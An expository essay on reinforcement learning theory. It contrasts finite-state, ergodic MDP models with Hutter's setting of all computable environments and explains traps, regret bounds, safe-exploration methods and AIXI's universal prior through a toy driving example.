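# Learning agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and why this matters for advanced AI

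## Environments, assumptions and what a learner may rule out

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a score for how well it is doing, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores. Such agents have beaten champions at Go and steered balloons through the stratosphere. Most of the theory behind them describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite list of situations, each fully visible to the agent, and in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action. The theory usually also assumes that no mistake is permanent. A smaller research tradition, which grew out of computer scientist Marcus Hutter's work, makes almost none of these assumptions. Its agents may face any surroundings that a computer could simulate, including ones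 that change over time, hide things from the agent, or make some mistakes impossible to undo.

The difference bears on safety. An agent that starts out ignorant has to try actions to learn what they do, and where mistakes can be permanent, one of those trials may destroy or incapacitate it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a result along these lines for the wider setting in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, and argued that the setting's breadth makes the danger fundamental. Whether they were right depends on the assumptions in each kind of model, and therefore on how some terms are defined.

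### The interaction loop and the value of a policy

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached some goal. Discrete time steps suit this example because, as Leike points out, a robot's electronics run at discrete frequencies.

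The history $h_{<t}$ is the record of all actions, observations and rewards before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action from the history, $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability of the next observation and reward from the history and the latest action, $\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t)$. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any history.

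A policy in this sense already includes the learning, since a single fixed policy can act one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, or respond to whatever the history suggests about the environment. In applied work, the word often means a trained network that no longer changes.

To compare policies one needs a score for the future. The plain sum of all future rewards may be infinite, so the theory gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, with the weights chosen to have a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$, after history $h_{<t}$, is then

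$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k .$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}$ stands for the average over all the futures that $\pi$ and $\nu$ could produce from that history, each counted by its probability. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total remaining weight, keeps the value between 0 and 1. Without that division, the value of every policy would shrink to zero as the remaining weight ran out, so any two policies would look equally good in the long run.

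The usual choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that, for deterministic environments, the formula then reduces to $(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. An agent that receives a reward of one half at every step therefore has a value of one half at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 95 per cent of the weight falls on the next 300 steps. This stretch is the agent's effective horizon, and the agent has little to gain or lose from anything later.

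The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can attain from the history $h_{<t}$ onward. Once an agent has wrecked itself, the optimal value is low too. An agent compared only with the best value still attainable may therefore count as optimal in a situation it should never have entered.

### Five assumptions that travel with the MDP

In the notation above, an environment is an MDP if the history drops out except for its last entry:

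$$\nu(o_t r_t \mid h_{<t} a_t) = \nu(o_t r_t \mid o_{t-1} a_t).$$

In a Markov decision process (MDP), researchers call the observations states. Some common assumptions about MDPs are part of the definition, and others are only customary. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) criticize the whole set of assumptions, and they add that switching to a model with hidden states would not by itself answer their criticism. The assumptions are worth considering separately, since a theory can drop one and keep the others.

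Full observability means that the agent can see everything relevant to its decision. Leike gives the example of a supermarket shopper who lacks it, because they can't see the empty shelf at home and have to remember what to buy. The standard way to model such cases is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which a hidden state produces what the agent sees. Agents that run on language models are now commonly described this way. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalises them through MDPs and POMDPs, and in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) the agent picks each action based on its observations and actions so far.

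Under the Markov property, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give an example that violates this property. An agent is rewarded for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records just the current requests and deliveries, the same delivery can earn a reward one time and nothing another time. In a task from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the agent is rewarded for visiting a coffee machine and then an office, so its position on the map does not determine the reward either.

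When a state leaves out relevant history, one can add it ("coffee ordered, not yet served"). Leike notes that a POMDP with infinitely many states can model any environment if each state is the entire history so far. So the Markov property alone rules out very little, and the main restriction is the finite number of states. The drawback of using whole histories as states is that no state ever recurs, because histories only get longer.

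An environment is stationary if its rules do not change over time. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) expresses this as a fixed transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a recommendation system that breaks stationarity because its repeated suggestions change its users' tastes, so the same suggestion later gets a different response. Seasons and ageing hardware also change the rules, without any influence from the agent. Stationarity is not sharply separate from full observability, because drift can be modelled as a slowly changing hidden quantity, as in *Balancing Plasticity and Stability*, which turns a changing world into a partly hidden one.

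Ergodicity is the assumption that matters most for safety. In an ergodic environment, the agent can get back to every state from every other, so no mistake is permanent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a non-ergodic environment, in which a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1 per cent chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more on average per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes an average of 99 deliveries before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and can continue earning points.

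An MDP can contain a trap, a situation from which better situations can never again be reached. For example, a finite-state MDP might have two states, "working" and "destroyed", with no transition from "destroyed" back to "working". Ergodicity would rule out traps, but it is an extra assumption, and a strong one for machines. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) observes that most physical systems violate it, since they would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent.

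Papers use "ergodic" in different senses. Leike calls an environment "ergodic" if every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, and "weakly communicating" if some policy does. Here, as in Cohen and colleagues' work, "ergodic" means the weaker condition, which is enough to guarantee a way back. Baumann and colleagues also apply the word to rewards, calling a reward process ergodic if the average along one endless run equals the average across many parallel runs at a single moment. Their robot's rewards are not ergodic in this sense either.

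Periodic resets return the agent to a starting point so that it can try again, and someone has to carry them out. In an example from *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a robot learning to close a door needs a person to open it between trials. The paper puts the typical interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which is a few seconds to a few minutes of operation. It suggests that an intervention every few hours or days might be reasonable for a working robot, which would mean 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps between resets.

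Resets also make an environment ergodic, because returning to the start after every episode gives the agent a way back from any state. For this reason, Bowling and Elelimy count the common episodic benchmarks as environments without permanent mistakes. Leike remarks that an agent that loses an Atari game can play the same game again, while a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from it. Mistakes in these benchmarks are recoverable because the experimenter resets the environment, and they may not be recoverable in a setting where nobody does.

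Behdin and colleagues write that ergodicity, stationarity and the ability to reset or revisit states rarely hold once an agent is in use. Bowling and Elelimy go further, telling their readers that they can never return to the state they were in before the sentence they are reading. Taken literally, this makes every real environment non-ergodic. But the reader in this example isn't harmed by being unable to go back. Safety depends on whether an agent can still reach good outcomes after a mistake, which is a much weaker requirement than returning to exactly the same state.

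### Environments a computer could simulate

The general setting drops all five assumptions and assumes only that the environment is computable, meaning that its probabilities are computable. Cohen and colleagues call a quantity computable if one program can produce a lower bound on it and another an upper bound, with the two bounds within $1/n$ of each other for any positive whole number $n$. The programs can therefore approximate a probability as precisely as required, though this may take a very long time.

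This class includes environments that drift, hide their state, have infinitely many states, contain traps, or never restart, as well as environments with none of these difficulties. The general setting lets everything depend on the full history, so it includes the MDP as a special case, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. Working in the general setting therefore leaves open whether the world has traps.

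Cohen and colleagues illustrate the class with an environment that shows the agent nothing and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's latest action correctly labels the current timestep's number as "prime" or "composite". At step 7 the agent should answer "prime", and at step 8 "composite". A few lines of code can simulate this environment, but no finite-state model can, even one with hidden states. If the agent answered "prime" at every step, a finite-state model with deterministic rewards would eventually repeat the same sequence of rewards, whereas the correct rewards would follow the primes, which never fall into a repeating pattern.

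Mistakes in this example also have no lasting effect, even though the environment is far outside the finite-state models. A wrong answer at step 9 loses one reward but doesn't change step 10. The two-state robot does fit a finite-state model, and it can still be lost for good. Whether an environment is finite-state therefore doesn't determine whether a mistake in it can be permanent.

### What the 2020 paper claims, and two ways to read it

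Cohen and colleagues prove, roughly, that an agent that explores enough to do well eventually in every computable environment will end up destroyed or incapacitated, given an assumption about its true environment. They wanted a general result because it is meant to be relevant to highly capable agents outside the laboratory, and "our world is not fully observable finite-state Markov". If the theorem covered only finite-state MDPs, they write, one could still expect the problem to disappear in practice as AI advances, as with self-driving car crashes. Because it covers far more, they consider the problem of safe exploration fundamental and do not expect it to go away so easily.

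The supermarket example is enough to establish their description of the world, but it does not by itself justify considering all computable environments. Ruling out finite-state MDPs still leaves many intermediate classes, such as POMDPs with finitely many hidden states, or infinite environments in which every mistake can be repaired. The forecast about cars is an illustration. Because a wrecked car stays wrecked, the forecast cannot depend on crashes being reversible.

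Much also depends on which agents the theorem covers. Cohen and colleagues extend it to every agent that acts, observes the reward that follows and "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment", a phrase that can be read in two ways.

On the guarantee reading, the agent must come to do well whichever computable environment it is in. One and the same policy $\pi$ has to satisfy, for every environment $\nu$ in the class,

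$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty,$$

with probability 1, or at least on average over time. This is the property that Lattimore and Hutter named asymptotic optimality.

On the weight reading, the agent starts with a prior $w$ that gives every computable environment some positive weight, $w(\nu) > 0$, and then acts to maximise its expected reward under those weights. The weights add up to 1 and there are infinitely many environments, so all but at most a million of them have a weight below one in a million. An environment with a very small weight barely affects the agent's decisions, whereas under the guarantee reading it counts as much as the most likely one.

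One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous. He had not excluded the possibility, since he gave it some weight, but he had no guarantee of doing well in a world where jumping from high enough would let him fly.

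The wording of the 2020 claim suggests an agent that gives every environment in the class a positive prior weight, but its theorems assume one that is guaranteed to behave near-optimally in all of them. The literature treats these as separate properties. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) define AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, by its positive prior on every environment in the class. They define near-optimal behaviour in all of those environments separately, and AIXI does not meet that definition.

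## The case for finite-state models with recoverable mistakes

An agent can be asymptotically optimal and still perform badly for its first billion steps, because the definition only concerns performance in the limit. Most reinforcement learning researchers make stronger assumptions about the environment. If it is a finite-state MDP in which no mistake is permanent, they can prove limits on how much reward an agent loses within a given number of steps, and they can write algorithms that run on an ordinary computer and stay within those limits.

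### A car that may or may not be replaced

A small model of driving shows what each assumption contributes. A car is in one of two states, "working" or "wrecked". At each step while the car is working, the driver chooses either "fast", which gives a reward of 1 but carries a 1 per cent chance of a wreck after the step, or "slow", which gives a reward of 0.8 and never causes a wreck. The discount factor is 0.99.

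Suppose first that a wreck costs one unrewarded step, after which the driver gets a new car. Let $V$ be the value of always driving fast, starting with a working car. The present step contributes $(1-0.99) \times 1 = 0.01$. With probability 0.99 the car still works at the next step, and the driver's prospects are again worth $V$, discounted once. With probability 0.01 the driver has to wait a step for the new car, so $V$ is discounted twice:

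$$V = 0.01 + 0.99\,(0.99\,V + 0.01 \times 0.99\,V), \qquad V = \frac{0.01}{0.010099} \approx 0.990.$$

If a wreck is permanent and pays nothing, the last term disappears:

$$V = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.99\,V, \qquad V = \frac{0.01}{0.0199} \approx 0.503.$$

Driving slowly is worth 0.8 in both versions.

| | Car replaced after one step | Wreck permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "fast" | 0.990 | 0.503 |
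| Value of "slow" | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Risk of a wreck per step at which the two are equally good | about 25% | about 0.25% |

Making the wreck permanent reverses the best choice and cuts the risk worth taking by a factor of 100. Yet both versions are finite-state MDPs with the same two states and two actions. They differ only in that the permanent wreck makes the second version non-ergodic.

A driver who knows the model can also choose correctly in the permanent version, by comparing 0.503 with 0.8. The choice becomes difficult when the driver has to learn the model by driving.

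### What the diameter measures

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a guarantee for agents that have to find out, and later papers still measure their own results against it. It concerns regret, which here means the reward an agent loses compared with a policy that was optimal from the start. If $\rho^*$ is the highest long-run average reward per step, the regret after $T$ steps is

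$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

There is no discounting in this formula, so a loss at step one million counts as much as a loss at step one.

The UCRL2 algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and uses the counts to put an error margin around every estimated reward and transition probability. Many MDPs fit within those margins. The algorithm selects the one that would allow the highest average reward, computes a near-optimal policy for it, follows that policy until the count for some action in some state has doubled, and then recalculates. The agent either collects high rewards or, if the optimistic guess was wrong, collects data that correct it.

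For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret of UCRL2 is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$34 \cdot D S \sqrt{A\,T \log (T/\delta)} .$$

Because this bound grows with the square root of $T$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero. Running the agent 100 times as long cuts the bound on its loss per step roughly tenfold.

The quantity $D$ is the diameter of the environment. For each pair of states, one takes the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages:

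$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps to reach } s' \text{ from } s \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

If a wrecked car can be replaced, getting from "wrecked" to "working" takes one step, while getting from "working" to "wrecked" takes 100 steps on average, even for a driver trying to wreck the car. The diameter is therefore 100.

In the proof, the diameter $D$ limits how much reward a mistake can lose. An agent in a bad state can reach a good one in at most $D$ steps on average, and no step gives a reward above 1, so starting in the bad state loses at most $D$ in total reward. A wrong estimate of a transition probability may land the agent in a worse state than it expected, which loses at most about $D$ times the size of the error. The errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries, and adding them up over all visits gives the $\sqrt{T}$.

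Some dependence on the diameter is unavoidable. Jaksch and colleagues show that, for large enough $S$, $A$, $D$ and $T$, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP. They also show that if the environment changes a limited number of times and its diameter never exceeds $D$, restarting UCRL2 on a fixed schedule keeps the regret to the order of $T^{2/3}$.

The constants in the 2010 bound are so large that, with $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for the replaceable car exceeds $T$, which is more than anyone could lose, until about step 2.3 billion. Later bounds are much better. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) follows several earlier papers in using the bias span instead of the diameter. The bias span is the largest difference in total reward between starting in one state and starting in another.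 For the replaceable car it is only about 0.99, because starting with a wreck loses one step's reward. The diameter is 100 because it includes the long time needed to wreck the car on purpose, even though a good driver has no reason to do so.

Only one earlier algorithm was both computationally efficient and optimal over long runs. Its guarantee reached the optimal rate only after a number of steps that Zamir and colleagues put at the tenth power of the bias span times $S^{40}A^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$ steps for a two-state car. Their own algorithm needs the square of the bias span times $S^3A$, or about 16 steps for the same car. Both figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors.

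The theory is close to complete when someone resets the agent after every episode. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best upper and lower bounds on regret in that setting now agree up to logarithmic factors. Resets also limit the damage from a crash to the rewards left in the current episode.

### Why a trap makes the bound empty

If a wreck is permanent, no policy leads from "wrecked" back to "working", so the diameter is infinite. The formula's bound is then also infinite and gives no guarantee about the regret.

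No proof can guarantee vanishing loss per step both when a wrecked car is replaced and when it is not, because no agent can achieve this. An agent that does not know which case it is in sees the same things in both until its first wreck, so it must behave the same way in both until then. To keep its loss per step near zero if cars are replaced, it has to drive fast on all but a vanishing share of steps, and an agent that keeps driving fast will eventually have a wreck. If the wreck is permanent, the agent then loses 0.8 per step for ever. An agent that always drives slowly is safe, but it loses about 0.19 per step for ever if cars are replaced.

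In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give a starker example, "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. They divide the known ways around this problem into three groups: assuming that the agent can recover from every error, giving it prior knowledge of the dangers, and letting it ask for help, for instance from a mentor.

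Theorists have relaxed the finite-diameter requirement, but the problem remains. *REGAL* (2012) allows for states that the agent leaves for good whatever it does, such as a start-up phase. It does not cover a permanent wreck, because a driver who goes slowly can stay in "working" for ever. When the diameter is finite, the expected regret of UCRL2 eventually grows only with the logarithm of $T$. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that an agent without prior knowledge cannot achieve this when the diameter is infinite, because it cannot distinguish a better state that it can never reach from one that it would reach only after a very long search.

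Zamir and colleagues also study a different measure of regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best policy from its current state. This measure doesn't require assuming that the agent can get back from the states it reaches. But like asymptotic optimality, it doesn't count the loss from falling into a trap, so the regret stops growing once the car is permanently wrecked. Plaut and colleagues therefore group it with the approaches that assume errors are recoverable.

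### How practitioners keep agents out of trouble

People who train agents for cars and robots know that real crashes are permanent. Most of their methods either give the agent the knowledge that the theorems show is necessary or let it make its mistakes where they do no harm.

Training in a simulator moves an agent's mistakes out of the real world. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. They used self-play, in which the other moving vehicles run copies of the same policy. One policy trained on 630 years of driving in at most ten days on a single graphics processor. For about half of the simulated cars, a collision ends the drive and stops all further reward, as in the permanent version of the toy model. The agent therefore learns from a model in which crashes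 are final, but the experimenters start another episode. Sisask and colleagues took the approach from an earlier system, Gigaflow, whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road.

Agents can gain knowledge from human demonstrations. Developers often build driving simulators from recordings of real traffic, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes. Recordings can also shape the policy itself. Cars trained only alongside copies of themselves may behave in ways that human drivers do not expect, so *SPACeR* (2025) adds a reward for driving like a reference model of human behaviour. However, *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method that penalises departures from human driving, because the penalty keeps the agent from exploring beyond what the recorded drivers did.

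In a constrained MDP, the agent has to maximise reward while keeping a safety score above a threshold (or, in some papers, a cost below a budget). Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, list driving, robotics, healthcare and language models among the uses. Their algorithm keeps both the regret and the total shortfall in safety to the order of $T^{2/3}$. Earlier work had achieved $\sqrt{T}$ in small finite models, under the stricter condition that every policy eventually visits every state. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the mathematical property behind their result still holds in environments with avoidable traps.

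A shortfall that grows more slowly than $T$ is acceptable for a budget, such as average energy use. It is much less reassuring for crashes, since the agent may go below the threshold while it is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, want the constraint to hold in every episode, including the first. Their method, SOOPER, starts from a cautious fallback policy obtained from a simulator or old data. Before each action, the agent adds the amount of its safety budget already used to a pessimistic estimate of how much more it would use if it took the action and then handed over to the fallback. If the total would exceed the budget, the fallback takes over. As the agent learns more, the pessimistic estimate falls and the fallback takes over less often.

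Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its cost budget throughout and by the end collected about twice the reward of the fallback policy. The proof assumes that the fallback is safe and that someone resets the agent between episodes. They name learning from a single run without resets as an open problem.

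Agents can also limit their exploration to places from which they can probably return. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel suppose that someone may recall the agent at a random moment. A policy is "$\delta$-safe" if the agent could then return home with probability at least $\delta$, given its current beliefs about the environment. The same return policy has to work whichever possible environment is the real one. If the way home is on the left in one environment and on the right in another, an agent that cannot tell them apart may not get home, even though a way home exists in both.

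Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it excludes some safe policies. They tested the method on a simulated rover crossing 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain. Each run's score measured how much it reduced uncertainty about the terrain. An explorer without safety limits scored 3,214 because it soon got stuck in a crater and could learn nothing more. The rover explored more with safety limits, scoring 7,680 with $\delta$ at 0.98 and 35,975 with $\delta$ at 0.70.

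A 0.98 probability of returning is still risky for an agent that makes many outings. If the rover made 35 outings, each with an independent 2 per cent risk of never getting home, the chance of losing it would be about one half.

An exploring agent needs both to avoid dangerous places and to be able to return from the places it visits. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared rovers that each checked only one of these conditions. The rover that avoided unsafe ground but ignored the way back quickly reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The agent in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) checks both. It starts from ground it knows to be safe, and it knows how its moves work and how fast the safety of the terrain can change with distance. It can then certify a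 nearby place without visiting it, provided that it can get there and back. On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, one sixth of which was too steep, it never entered an unsafe square, while an older method did so once.

To avoid irreversible mistakes in finite-state models, these methods rely on prior knowledge of a safe starting point, a safe fallback, or a limit on how abruptly conditions can change.

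### Accuracy where the task needs it

Cohen and colleagues think the usual assumptions are worse than ordinary simplifications. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is not Gaussian, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in the real world, a possibility its designers did not account for.

Defenders of finite-state models can reply that a model only has to be accurate about the task at hand. The toy driving model leaves out nearly everything about cars, but a driver who knows that wrecks are permanent and estimates the risk of one at above about 0.25 per cent per step will correctly drive slowly. The true risk is 1 per cent, so even a very rough estimate is good enough. On this view, Cohen and colleagues have a good argument against assuming ergodicity where it is false, but adding a "wrecked" state with no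 way out fixes the problem and keeps the model finite.

Theorems support parts of this reply. Murali and colleagues prove that if their agent's error in estimating rewards is at most $\bar\beta$, it loses at most $2\bar\beta$ in value compared with the best policy within the region it has certified as safe, with value normalised as in the definition above. Small errors in this part of the model therefore reduce value only slightly. The designer also doesn't always need to know the right states beforehand. In *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the agent receives several candidate ways of summarising its history as a finite state, at least one of which gives a true MDP, and still achieves a regret guarantee. However, the proof applies the UCRL2 bound to the correct summary, so it also needs a finite diameter.

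The driving experiments support the reply and also show where it can fail. Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated car slightly different steering and acceleration, and hid the differences from the policy. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed simulator, so adding some deliberate uncertainty made a crude model more useful. But the designers had drawn the stop lines at traffic lights only across the lane entering the junction, which was accurate enough for cars that stay in lane. Training produced cars that sometimes didn't. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had moved into the oncoming lane and driven around the end of the line.

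They found the error by watching recordings from another simulator, where it hurt nobody. The defenders expect to close such gaps in the same way, by testing the agent where it can do no harm, finding what the model lacks, and adding it. This method is well suited to a task such as driving through Tartu, where designers can list most of the hazards and rehearse them. Plaut and colleagues doubt that it is enough for more general agents, which they expect to meet situations in use that no laboratory had prepared them for.

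## The case for admitting every computable environment

A company that trains a car to drive through Tartu can decide much of what the model must contain because it knows what the car is for. Marcus Hutter was interested in machines whose designers have no such knowledge. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) observes that even unlimited computing power would not solve artificial intelligence. It would make perfect chess trivial, because a computer could search through every possible game, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated these problems precisely. He proposed AIXI as a way to state them all at once, as the problem of collecting reward in an unknown environment. The only assumption is that the environment is computable.

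### From a general agent to a general class

The argument for such a wide class starts from the range of tasks the agent might be given. Lattimore and Hutter want an agent that begins with no knowledge and can learn chess, Go, driving, mowing the lawn or anything else. A designer who does not know the task cannot decide which parts of the world to leave out of the model. The agent's environment is therefore everything that can affect its observations and rewards, including the people who assign its tasks and any other machines it deals with.

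That environment hides most of its state, changes over time and contains traps. It also never repeats exactly, so an algorithm such as UCRL2, which relies on repeated visits to the same states, would never collect enough data about any of them. An agent there has to learn from situations that only resemble the present one.

An agent cannot learn by repeated trials that a trap, like driving off a cliff, is fatal. It has to infer this from other evidence, such as what happened after smaller falls, and its conclusion depends on which similarities it considers relevant.

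Defenders of finite models would let the designer decide which resemblances matter by choosing the states, but defenders of the general setting reply that the designer then has to justify that choice. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, base this reply on the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats chance on most logically possible problems. In their example, a learner has to discover a function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to predict what 0 gives.

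The three observations fit $19^{16}$ functions, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of these give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess 0, because they would assume the function leaves every number unchanged. Another function that fits is $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, reduced to its remainder after division by 19, which gives 9. The observations alone give no reason to prefer either answer.

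Past success cannot settle the matter without a further assumption, because the same counting applies to a series of problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes some function from birth, and each day a creature survives only if it gives the right answer for that day's number. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, every creature alive after three days has answered all three correctly. But if the original population was an even sample of all possible functions, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Natural selection can improve on chance only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

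This argument also rules out making no assumptions at all, because an agent that treated every logically possible future as equally likely would learn nothing from experience. Agents can learn in the general setting only because they favour some environments over others, and Ebtekar and colleagues recommend favouring those that short programs can compute. Given such a preference, experience can also support narrower assumptions. A designer who has studied brakes and traffic for years may have good reason to model a car with a few states. The argument is no reason to reject such models, but anyone who rules out environments for an agent whose tasks and surroundings are unknown must justify doing so.

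### Why the class stops at computable environments

Lattimore and Hutter consider only computable environments, and they justify this limit with a claim about physics. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute anything that is intuitively computable. A stronger version holds that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. If so, every environment an agent could meet is computable. Lattimore and Hutter call the computable environments "the largest interesting class" and describe the restriction to them as "more philosophical" than their other assumptions.

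Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind rely on the same premise in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They call it widely accepted but not undisputed, and mention Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new and possibly incomputable physics. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg points out that computability is itself an assumption about nature, and one that is "hard to evaluate", so a method that relies on it is not free of assumptions.

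The safety argument depends only partly on the premise that physics is computable. If physics turned out to be incomputable, the class of computable environments might not contain the real world, and theorems about the class might not cover it. But an agent still could not observe the world's full state, and the world would still contain traps. Doubts about the premise are therefore a reason to want an even wider class rather than to return to ergodic MDPs.

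### The universal prior and AIXI

An agent that admits every computable environment needs a starting weight for each one. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of all these environments. AIXI combines them into a single mixture environment, $\xi$:

$$\xi(o_{1:t}r_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\; \nu(o_{1:t}r_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}), \qquad w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)} .$$

The left side is the probability that the agent assigns, before it has any experience, to a sequence of observations and rewards if it takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The right side adds up the probabilities that each environment $\nu$ gives that sequence, each multiplied by the environment's prior weight $w(\nu)$. The exponent $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights are the universal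 prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964 for predicting sequences and Hutter extended to agents that act.

As experience comes in, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to what actually happened:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\prod_{k<t} \nu(o_k r_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)}{\xi(o_{<t}r_{<t} \mid a_{<t})} .$$

The denominator makes the new weights add up to 1. Suppose one environment's program is 10 bits longer than another's, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If the environment with the longer program gives every observation a probability of 1 and the other gives each a probability of one half, their weights are equal after ten observations.

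AIXI is the policy that maximises the weighted average of its values in all these environments:

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) .$$

The symbol $\arg\max_\pi$ means "the policy $\pi$ for which the following quantity is largest". The formula uses the history $h_{<t}$ in place of states.

The toy car shows how such an agent handles a possible trap. Suppose AIXI's experience has ruled out every environment except the two versions of the car, one with a replaceable wreck and one with a permanent wreck. Driving fast has a value of 0.990 in the first version and 0.503 in the second. If the permanent version has more than 39 per cent of the weight, the average value of driving fast is below 0.8, the value of driving slowly, so AIXI drives slowly. No agent can guarantee a vanishing loss in both versions, but AIXI can choose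 without such a guarantee. If it drives slowly, it never finds out which version it was in.

The same example shows that AIXI's behavior can depend on the language in which programs are written, or more formally on the choice of universal computer to run them, which is a weakness of the universal prior. If the two programs are equally long in the chosen language, each version has half the weight and AIXI drives slowly. If the program for the permanent version is one bit longer, its share falls to a third and AIXI drives fast.

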